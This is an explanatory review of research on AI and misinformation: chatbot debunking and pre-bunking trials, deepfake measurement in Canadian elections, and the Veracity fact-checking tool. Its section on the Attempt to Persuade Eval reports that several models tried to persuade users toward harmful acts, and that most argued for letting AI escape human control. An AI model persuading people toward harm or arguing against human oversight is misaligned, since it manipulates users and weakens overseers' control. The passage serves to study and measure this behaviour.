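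Debunking can also work on new events, where the detectors of 2021 failed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in these theories even without a large body of corrective evidence to draw on. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump with an AI were later less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second, though the evidence for this effect is much weaker than for the immediate one.

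Debunking seems to work mainly through facts. In the experiments behind *Just the Facts* (2026), it still worked when the AI disclosed that it was trying to persuade, when its answers were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the dialogue. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers barred the AI from using factual evidence and arguments. That fits the result of the truth constraint, which took away some of the bunkers' best material but none of the debunkers'.

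*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), describes experiments in three countries where short AI dialogues shifted voters' preferences, with part of the effect lasting more than a month. It also cites an estimate that a chatbot persuades about as well per person as a video advertisement, but that getting voters to talk to one costs too much for it to compete at scale. The conspiracy experiments avoided this obstacle by recruiting from a survey marketplace, and a chatbot that people already use every day would avoid it too.

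### Warning voters before they meet a rumour

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) tested a cheaper approach called pre-bunking, which shows people a weakened form of a false claim, together with the facts, before they see the claim itself. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes the experiment, which began before the 2024 US election with 4,293 registered voters. The researchers assigned each voter one of five rumours, on subjects such as voting machines and voter rolls. Some voters read a short AI-written article answering the rumour, and others read a neutral one about remote work. Both groups then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart.

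Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among voters who had read the neutral article, and fell slightly among those who had read the pre-bunking article. The protection was smaller a week later but still present. Human experts had refined the instructions for writing the articles, but the AI's articles then worked equally well with or without human review.

On a 100-point scale, 0.43 would be about 4 points, roughly a third of what bunking achieved in Studies 1 and 2. The two figures do not fairly compare a news article with a chatbot, because the voters did not choose their rumour and did not have to be unsure about it. Unlike the conspiracy experiments, though, the pre-bunking study had a neutral comparison group and a later measurement. Its results varied by rumour. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), an earlier version of the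 study, offers several possible reasons, including that the AI's articles differed and that some rumours were more prominent than others.

The same team then tested whether a conversation works better than an article. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, gave 5,432 voters matching content as an article or through a chatbot. The article lowered belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot did, consistent with the finding in *Just the Facts* that a single message can replace a dialogue. But only a tenth of the voters got the article, so the study could have missed a small difference. Prebunking also raised trust in elections at first, but the gain was smaller once voters knew who had won. The team is now working with state officials on chatbots that draw on each state's election laws, according to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election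 Misinformation*.

### Whether a model will try to persuade

The conspiracy experiments mainly measure how well a model persuades when it complies with a request to do so. *It's the Thought that Counts*, by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, including Godbout, Costello and Pelrine (2025), measures whether it complies. Its test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, counts content as an attempt if it appears aimed at changing or reinforcing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds.

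The test has 600 topics in six groups of 100, from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to acts that almost everyone would condemn, such as mass murder and torture. One model is instructed to persuade a user, played by GPT-4o, who starts out disbelieving a statement on the topic. The two talk for three rounds. Another copy of GPT-4o then judges whether each message attempts to persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals. Because no real person takes part, the researchers can test topics that would be unethical to try on people.

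Every model argued for all the harmless statements, and most also argued for conspiracy theories and for letting AI escape human control. On the clearly harmful topics, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade in around 30 per cent of cases. GPT-4o tried on 59 of the 100 topics, but refused every time a user asked for direct help with the same acts. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed almost never refused to persuade.

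The automatic judge is reasonably reliable, agreeing with the majority of three human raters on 84 per cent of a sample that deliberately included many hard cases. When other models replaced the judge or the simulated user, GPT-4o's rate on the harmful topics ranged from 56 to 74 per cent. Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors later used the same method to decide whether a chatbot had complied with its instructions.

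A high score does not mean that a model would convince anyone. Some of the attempts that Kowal and colleagues print are clumsy, and models made fewer attempts as conversations went on. The test also covers only models openly told to persuade, so a model that steered its users without such an instruction could pass. The researchers call for other tests to detect such steering. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025.

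### Learning from an AI that makes mistakes

An AI does not have to be right all the time to improve what people believe, as a physics trial from the group suggests. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) describes an AI "peer" that helps students correct common misconceptions about Newtonian mechanics. The researchers told students in advance that it could get up to 40 per cent of questions wrong. They randomly assigned 165 students to talk with the peer about the physics or to have a discussion about the history of physics. The first group scored 10.5 percentage points higher on the final test. Its normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that students actually achieved, was more than 20 points higher. (A student who goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, or 50 per cent.)

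The researchers also found early signs that students improved whether or not the AI had been correct, possibly because the warning made them check its reasoning. But the comparison group did not practise the tested concepts, so the trial mainly shows that talking through a physics problem helps more than talking about history. To find out whether the warning helped, the researchers would need a third group that used the same AI without the warning.

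McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people in a Penn State University study trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for verifying the answers made them more sceptical, which is some evidence that prompting people to check answers makes a difference.

### Simulated social networks

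All these experiments deal with one person at a time, but false claims spread through networks. To study this spread, the group has built simulated social media, such as SandboxSocial, in which language models play the users. SIMPACT is a toolkit for turning records of real users' activity into data for training and testing the simulated ones. The group used it to make BluePrint, a dataset built from public political posts on the social network Bluesky. BluePrint combines many users into typical personas, partly to protect their privacy, and a model's task is to predict what a persona would do next.

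A simulator lets researchers release the same influence campaign twice, once with a countermeasure and once without, which they could not ethically do to real users. If the simulated users behave realistically, the simulator can show how a change to the feed alters the spread of a post. It is much less certain that simulated users change their minds as people do. Kowal and colleagues do not count the simulated user's beliefs as a result, since many researchers dispute whether language models are adequate stand-ins for human thinking. Training on real posts solves only part of the problem, because a simulator could reproduce people's posts perfectly and still miss a change in their beliefs. In Study 4, for example, three of the models raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points but barely changed what those people were willing to post.

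## Observations of elections, the web and a public fact-checking tool

To measure how much AI-made material voters come across in a real campaign, researchers have to collect and count what people post, because experiments and simulations cannot show this. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, including Godbout and Rabbany, did this for the federal election of 28 April 2025 in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2026).

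### Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian election

The team gathered 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April, mostly by searching for political keywords such as the party leaders' names. A program then labelled each image as real or AI-generated. The study calls every AI-generated image a deepfake, whether it is an obvious cartoon of a politician or a forged news photograph.

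The program was trained largely on OpenFake, a dataset that Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (*OPENFAKE*, 2025) built because existing collections relied on outdated image generators and often showed only single faces. OpenFake has three million real images from the web and 963,000 synthetic ones. The team made the synthetic images by having one model describe real pictures and giving those descriptions to a range of image generators. Real and fake images therefore show the same kinds of subject, so a detector cannot score well just by learning that, say, pictures of protests are usually fake. The text datasets that the group criticised allowed shortcuts of this kind.

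People find such images hard to judge. In a survey, 100 participants each judged 24 images, half of them real, and were right 71 per cent of the time. They recognised 49 per cent of the fakes made by Google's Imagen 3 and between 68 and 81 per cent of those from the other four recent generators. Mila's *Unmasking deepfakes with AI* gives a detection rate of about half for modern fakes in general, but in this survey that matches only the Imagen 3 result. A detector trained on OpenFake classified every survey image correctly, though it had trained on other images from the same generators. On images that had circulated on social media, its F1 score was 0.86. Versions trained on two older datasets instead scored 0.08 and 0.26.

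For the election study, the researchers trained a new detector on more than five million images. They tested it on hand-checked images from the same election posts, of which 1,057 were real and 163 were deepfakes. It correctly identified 99.2 per cent of the real images and 77.9 per cent of the deepfakes.

Two other models supplied the remaining labels. Qwen3-VL, which processes images and text together, sorted the flagged posts into seven kinds of apparent intent: defamatory, conspiratorial, propaganda, fabricated (imitating a realistic or news image), hateful, benign (such as satire) and non-political. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, classified each author as left- or right-leaning based on five recent posts. The team checked the political labels for 200 authors and found them accurate, but does not describe a similar check of the intent labels.

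The detector flagged 5.9 per cent of all images: 7.9 per cent on X, 3.3 per cent on Reddit and 2.2 per cent on Bluesky. Livernoche and colleagues call this an underestimate, because the detector misses about a fifth of fakes. But it also flags 0.8 per cent of real images, which pushes the figure the other way. If p is the true share of deepfakes, then

flagged share = 0.779p + 0.008(1 − p)

p = (flagged share − 0.008) / 0.771

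For the three platforms together, p is (0.059 − 0.008) / 0.771, or about 6.6 per cent, so the overall figure of 5.9 per cent is slightly low. The same calculation for Bluesky gives 1.8 per cent, less than the published 2.2. False alarms would make up about a third of the flags on Bluesky and about a tenth on X. These corrections are rough because the false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent is based on only about eight misjudged images.

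The paper reports that the detector flagged 9.2 per cent of images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9 per cent from left-leaning ones. The table gives separate figures for the two larger platforms. Reddit had only 103 posts from accounts with a known leaning, too few to compare.

| Share of images flagged | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.5% of 27,306 | 9.7% of 51,764 | 6.5% of 42,098 |
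| Bluesky | 2.0% of 36,903 | 1.7% of 3,096 | 2.7% of 25,171 |
| All three platforms | 3.9% | 9.2% | 5.0% |

Much of the overall gap comes from where people post. X had the most deepfakes from every group, and it hosted 94 per cent of the right-leaning posts but only 42 per cent of the left-leaning ones. If left-leaning posts had been distributed across the platforms in the same way as right-leaning ones, about 6.2 per cent of them would have been flagged, and the gap would shrink from more than 5 points to about 3. The gap reverses slightly on Bluesky, but this means little because right-leaning accounts there had only 53 flagged images. The remaining difference on X is between posts rather than people, so a few prolific accounts may explain part of it.

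Few people saw the deepfakes. Six months after the election, they had drawn 0.5 per cent of the views on X, although they made up 7.9 per cent of the image posts collected there. Politically harmful ones had drawn 0.1 per cent. Nearly half of the deepfakes (49.4 per cent) were benign or non-political, and most of the accounts that posted many deepfakes had modest followings. Realistic fabrications were rarer but drew more views than most other political types. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that a few believable forgeries are more dangerous than many crude ones. That is plausible, but the study measured only how much attention the images received, not whether anyone believed them.

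The study also left out video, so it missed the campaign's best-known deepfake. A day before the vote, a TikTok video began to spread in which a cloned voice made Prime Minister Mark Carney seem to announce that older vehicles would be phased out. According to DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025), the original drew more than two million views despite being labelled as AI-generated. Two copies posted on X in May, after the study period had ended, drew 2.4 million and 1.5 million. Influencers then repeated the claim without the footage, and one of their videos reached almost four million views. An image detector would not have caught any of these videos, though a tool that checks claims might have caught the influencers' version if a viewer had used it.

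A larger monitoring project reached a similar conclusion. In *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election*, Bridgman, Phillips and colleagues found widespread AI-generated fake news, including imitations of the broadcasters CBC and CTV, but judged that it had little immediate effect on the election. They regard 2025 as a warning and think the problem could become catastrophic for public trust.

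### False messages in the 2022 Quebec campaign

Camille Thibault, who led the group's review of 75 datasets, studied false text in an earlier election campaign as part of a master's degree under Godbout. The research covers more than two million political messages that about 274,000 users posted on Twitter around the 2022 Quebec provincial election. IVADO's *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026) reports that 640,000 of the messages, or 31.8 per cent, were false. The daily share ranged from 25 to 39 per cent.

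Thibault's project labelled only 3,051 posts by hand, so a program presumably classified the rest. IVADO gives neither the definition of a false message nor the program's error rate, and both could greatly change the result. If the program caught 80 per cent of false messages and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of true ones, the real share would be (0.318 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or about 20 per cent. The definition matters as much, because campaign messages contain many opinions, predictions and jokes, which are neither true nor false. Until those details are public, 31.8 per cent is best read as a sign that false claims were common among political tweets.

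Godbout warns that publishing a false message does not mean that many people saw it, let alone that it changed anyone's vote. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Quebec Election Misinformation Project*, a separate study of the same election, supports this caution. It combined social media monitoring with surveys before and after the vote, and found that misinformation came largely from a small group of people who deeply distrust government and the media, and that the average Quebecer saw relatively little of it. The two results are compatible, since a small, active community can write a large share of the tweets even if few outsiders read them.

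### AI in more recent elections

Before the 2025 federal election, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) counted 102 reported cases of generative AI being used to influence or interfere with elections in 2023 and 2024. These cases affected 41 elections, 27 per cent of those held. The centre still thought it very unlikely (roughly a 10 to 30 per cent chance) that AI or disinformation would fundamentally undermine the next Canadian election.

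Quebec voted again in October 2026, when much better AI tools were available. Agence Science-Presse's *L'IA et les élections* (2026) reports that AI-generated content did not have the impact people had feared, and that nobody had yet linked such content to the result of any election. The article also cites an estimate that one Quebecer in five had used AI during the campaign to compare parties and candidates. A chatbot's mistakes may matter more to these voters than fake images in a feed, and neither the deepfake study nor Thibault's research would detect those mistakes.

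The next month, researchers identified at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that combined real influencers' faces with AI-generated voices to make the influencers appear to say divisive things about subjects such as Alberta's referendum and the Quebec election. Serapio (2026) reports in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation* that about 3,000 of the accounts' videos drew more than 20 million views in three months. The study, which news reports attribute to McGill, comes from the university's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, not from Rabbany's lab. The researchers could not identify the operators, though they think the network was run from outside North America.

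The twenty million views average under 7,000 per video. Calculating a share like the 0.1 per cent on X would require the total number of political videos watched in those months. View counts also do not measure persuasion. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that the reassuring result for still images in 2025 also holds for the video platforms of 2026.

### How the Veracity tool works

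The group's own response to false claims is Veracity, a free, open-source website that anyone can use. Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, in *Veracity*, present it partly as a reply to the social media companies that have cut back moderation and left users to judge claims for themselves. It builds on the group's web retrieval agent and works as follows:

1. The user pastes in a claim, a headline or an excerpt, on a page that resembles a messaging app.
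2. The language model, Llama 3.3, considers what it already knows from its training.
3. If the model decides that it needs evidence, a search agent looks for sources on the web.
4. The system attaches a credibility rating to the sources, and the model gives more weight to those with high ratings. A major news agency counts for more than a little-known site.
5. The model produces a reliability score from 0 (completely false or unreliable) to 100 (completely true or reliable) and explains it. The user also sees the sources and their ratings.

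Veracity shows a short message above the explanation on whether to share the claim. The message is favourable only if the score is over 60. If the score were a well-calibrated probability, about four in ten claims with a score of 61 would be false, and few people would want to share claims with that score. Curtis and colleagues do not report how often claims with a given score turn out to be true, or test the finished tool's accuracy. Veracity uses deliberately mild wording and never calls a claim "completely false", because Godbout wants people to check for themselves.

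In May 2026 the Canadian Senate added Veracity to the resources it offers senators and their staff. Godbout had presented the tool to a parliamentary study group the month before, and the office of the Senate's law clerk then adopted it. This shows that a public institution finds the tool useful enough to offer, but not that its verdicts are accurate.

IVADO, which has funded some of the group's work, acknowledges the tool's faults. The same claim can get slightly different results at different times, and questions that depend on an unstated date cause problems. Coverage is weaker in French, a drawback for a tool made in Quebec. In one French demonstration, Wikipedia ranked as the most credible source, and the same test in English found sources missing from the French version. GPT-4 also did worse in French on the group's own LIAR-New test. The tool uses Llama 3.3, a 2024 model that the team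 did not build and can steer only through instructions. The credibility ratings are fixed, so a site keeps its rating even if it changes hands or starts publishing fabrications, and new sites have no rating.

### Rating websites by their links and text

CrediBench, the group's website dataset, could be used to replace the fixed ratings in Veracity. Those ratings come from a 2023 collection that combines the judgements of six expert sources but covers only 11,520 websites. CrediBench's snapshot for December 2024 alone contains 45 million sites and one billion links between them, along with text from their pages.

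Kondrup and colleagues train a model on the expert ratings so that it can rate other sites. One part of the model turns a site's text into a list of numbers representing its content. Another part, a graph neural network, describes the site using the sites it is linked to, directly or through other sites. Including sites up to three links away worked best in the team's tests. A final step combines the two descriptions into a credibility score between 0 and 1. The table shows how far, on average, the predictions were from the experts' ratings for sites the model had not trained on.

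| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Giving every site the average rating | 0.167 |
| GPT-5-mini, from the site's name | 0.162 |
| GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 |
| Simple statistics about links | 0.145 |
| Graph neural network, links only | 0.128 |
| Text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over several months | 0.107 |

The best version cuts the error by about a third compared with giving every site the average rating, while asking a language model barely reduces it. Because the links and text come from a monthly archive of the web, the scores could be updated every month. Regular updates matter because the web changes quickly. Only 19 per cent of the links recorded in the last three months of 2024 were present in all three. IVADO reports that the team is working on ratings for Veracity that change with a site's content and links.

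However, an average can hide serious errors, and the best model's largest was 0.515, half the length of the scale. An error that large could be harmful in Veracity, because Su, Yang and Zhang found that changing only the trust labels on sources can change a search agent's verdict. The model also learns to imitate the experts' ratings, so it will reproduce any bias in them. A single score for a whole site suits a newspaper better than a site where anyone can post, such as Reddit, which appeared among Veracity's sources in one demonstration.

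The paper also reports 85 per cent accuracy at sorting sites into credible and not credible, against 56 per cent for the best earlier method. This result is mainly about phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. The great majority of the 662,575 labelled sites come from lists of phishing sites and the legitimate sites collected alongside them, and fewer than 5,000 come from lists about misinformation. A model trained only on those few was 47 per cent accurate on the full mixture, worse than guessing. The features that distinguish misinformation sites evidently do not help to spot phishing sites, so success with one is poor evidence of success with the other.

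### Whether more information helps

Better ratings would improve Veracity's answers, but some of the tool's creators have questioned whether giving people answers is the right approach. In the position paper *Rethinking Anti-Misinformation AI*, which Rabbany co-wrote, Sujaya, Pelrine and colleagues (2025) argue that most research in this field produces more information for users to process, an approach that struggles to have a meaningful effect in practice, and they call for work in other directions.

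The criticism applies to Veracity. A user has to doubt a claim, leave the page where it appeared, paste it into the tool and read a score, an explanation and a list of sources. People who do all this are probably not the ones most likely to be fooled. Those who believed the influencers' story about Carney and old cars would have had no reason to check it.

Veracity's designers could reply that the tool also saves reading, since its score and advice on sharing take seconds to read and users would otherwise have to find and weigh sources themselves. They could add that facts from an AI changed people's minds in the debunking experiments. That is a fair answer to the claim that information does not work, but it does not show that people will look at the information, because the experiments recruited their participants and Veracity relies on people choosing to visit. Because the code is open,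 another team could build the checker into a browser or a messaging app, where using it would take less effort.

Neither Curtis and colleagues nor IVADO reports any trial of Veracity's effect on its users. Visitors can rate an analysis from one to five stars and leave a comment, but this feedback records whether they liked the answer, not whether their beliefs became more accurate. The tool could even be harmful. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) cites research showing that fact-checks from language models can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. A trial of Veracity would therefore have to include true claims as well as false ones. If researchers tested it only on false claims, a tool that made its users doubt everything would look like a success.
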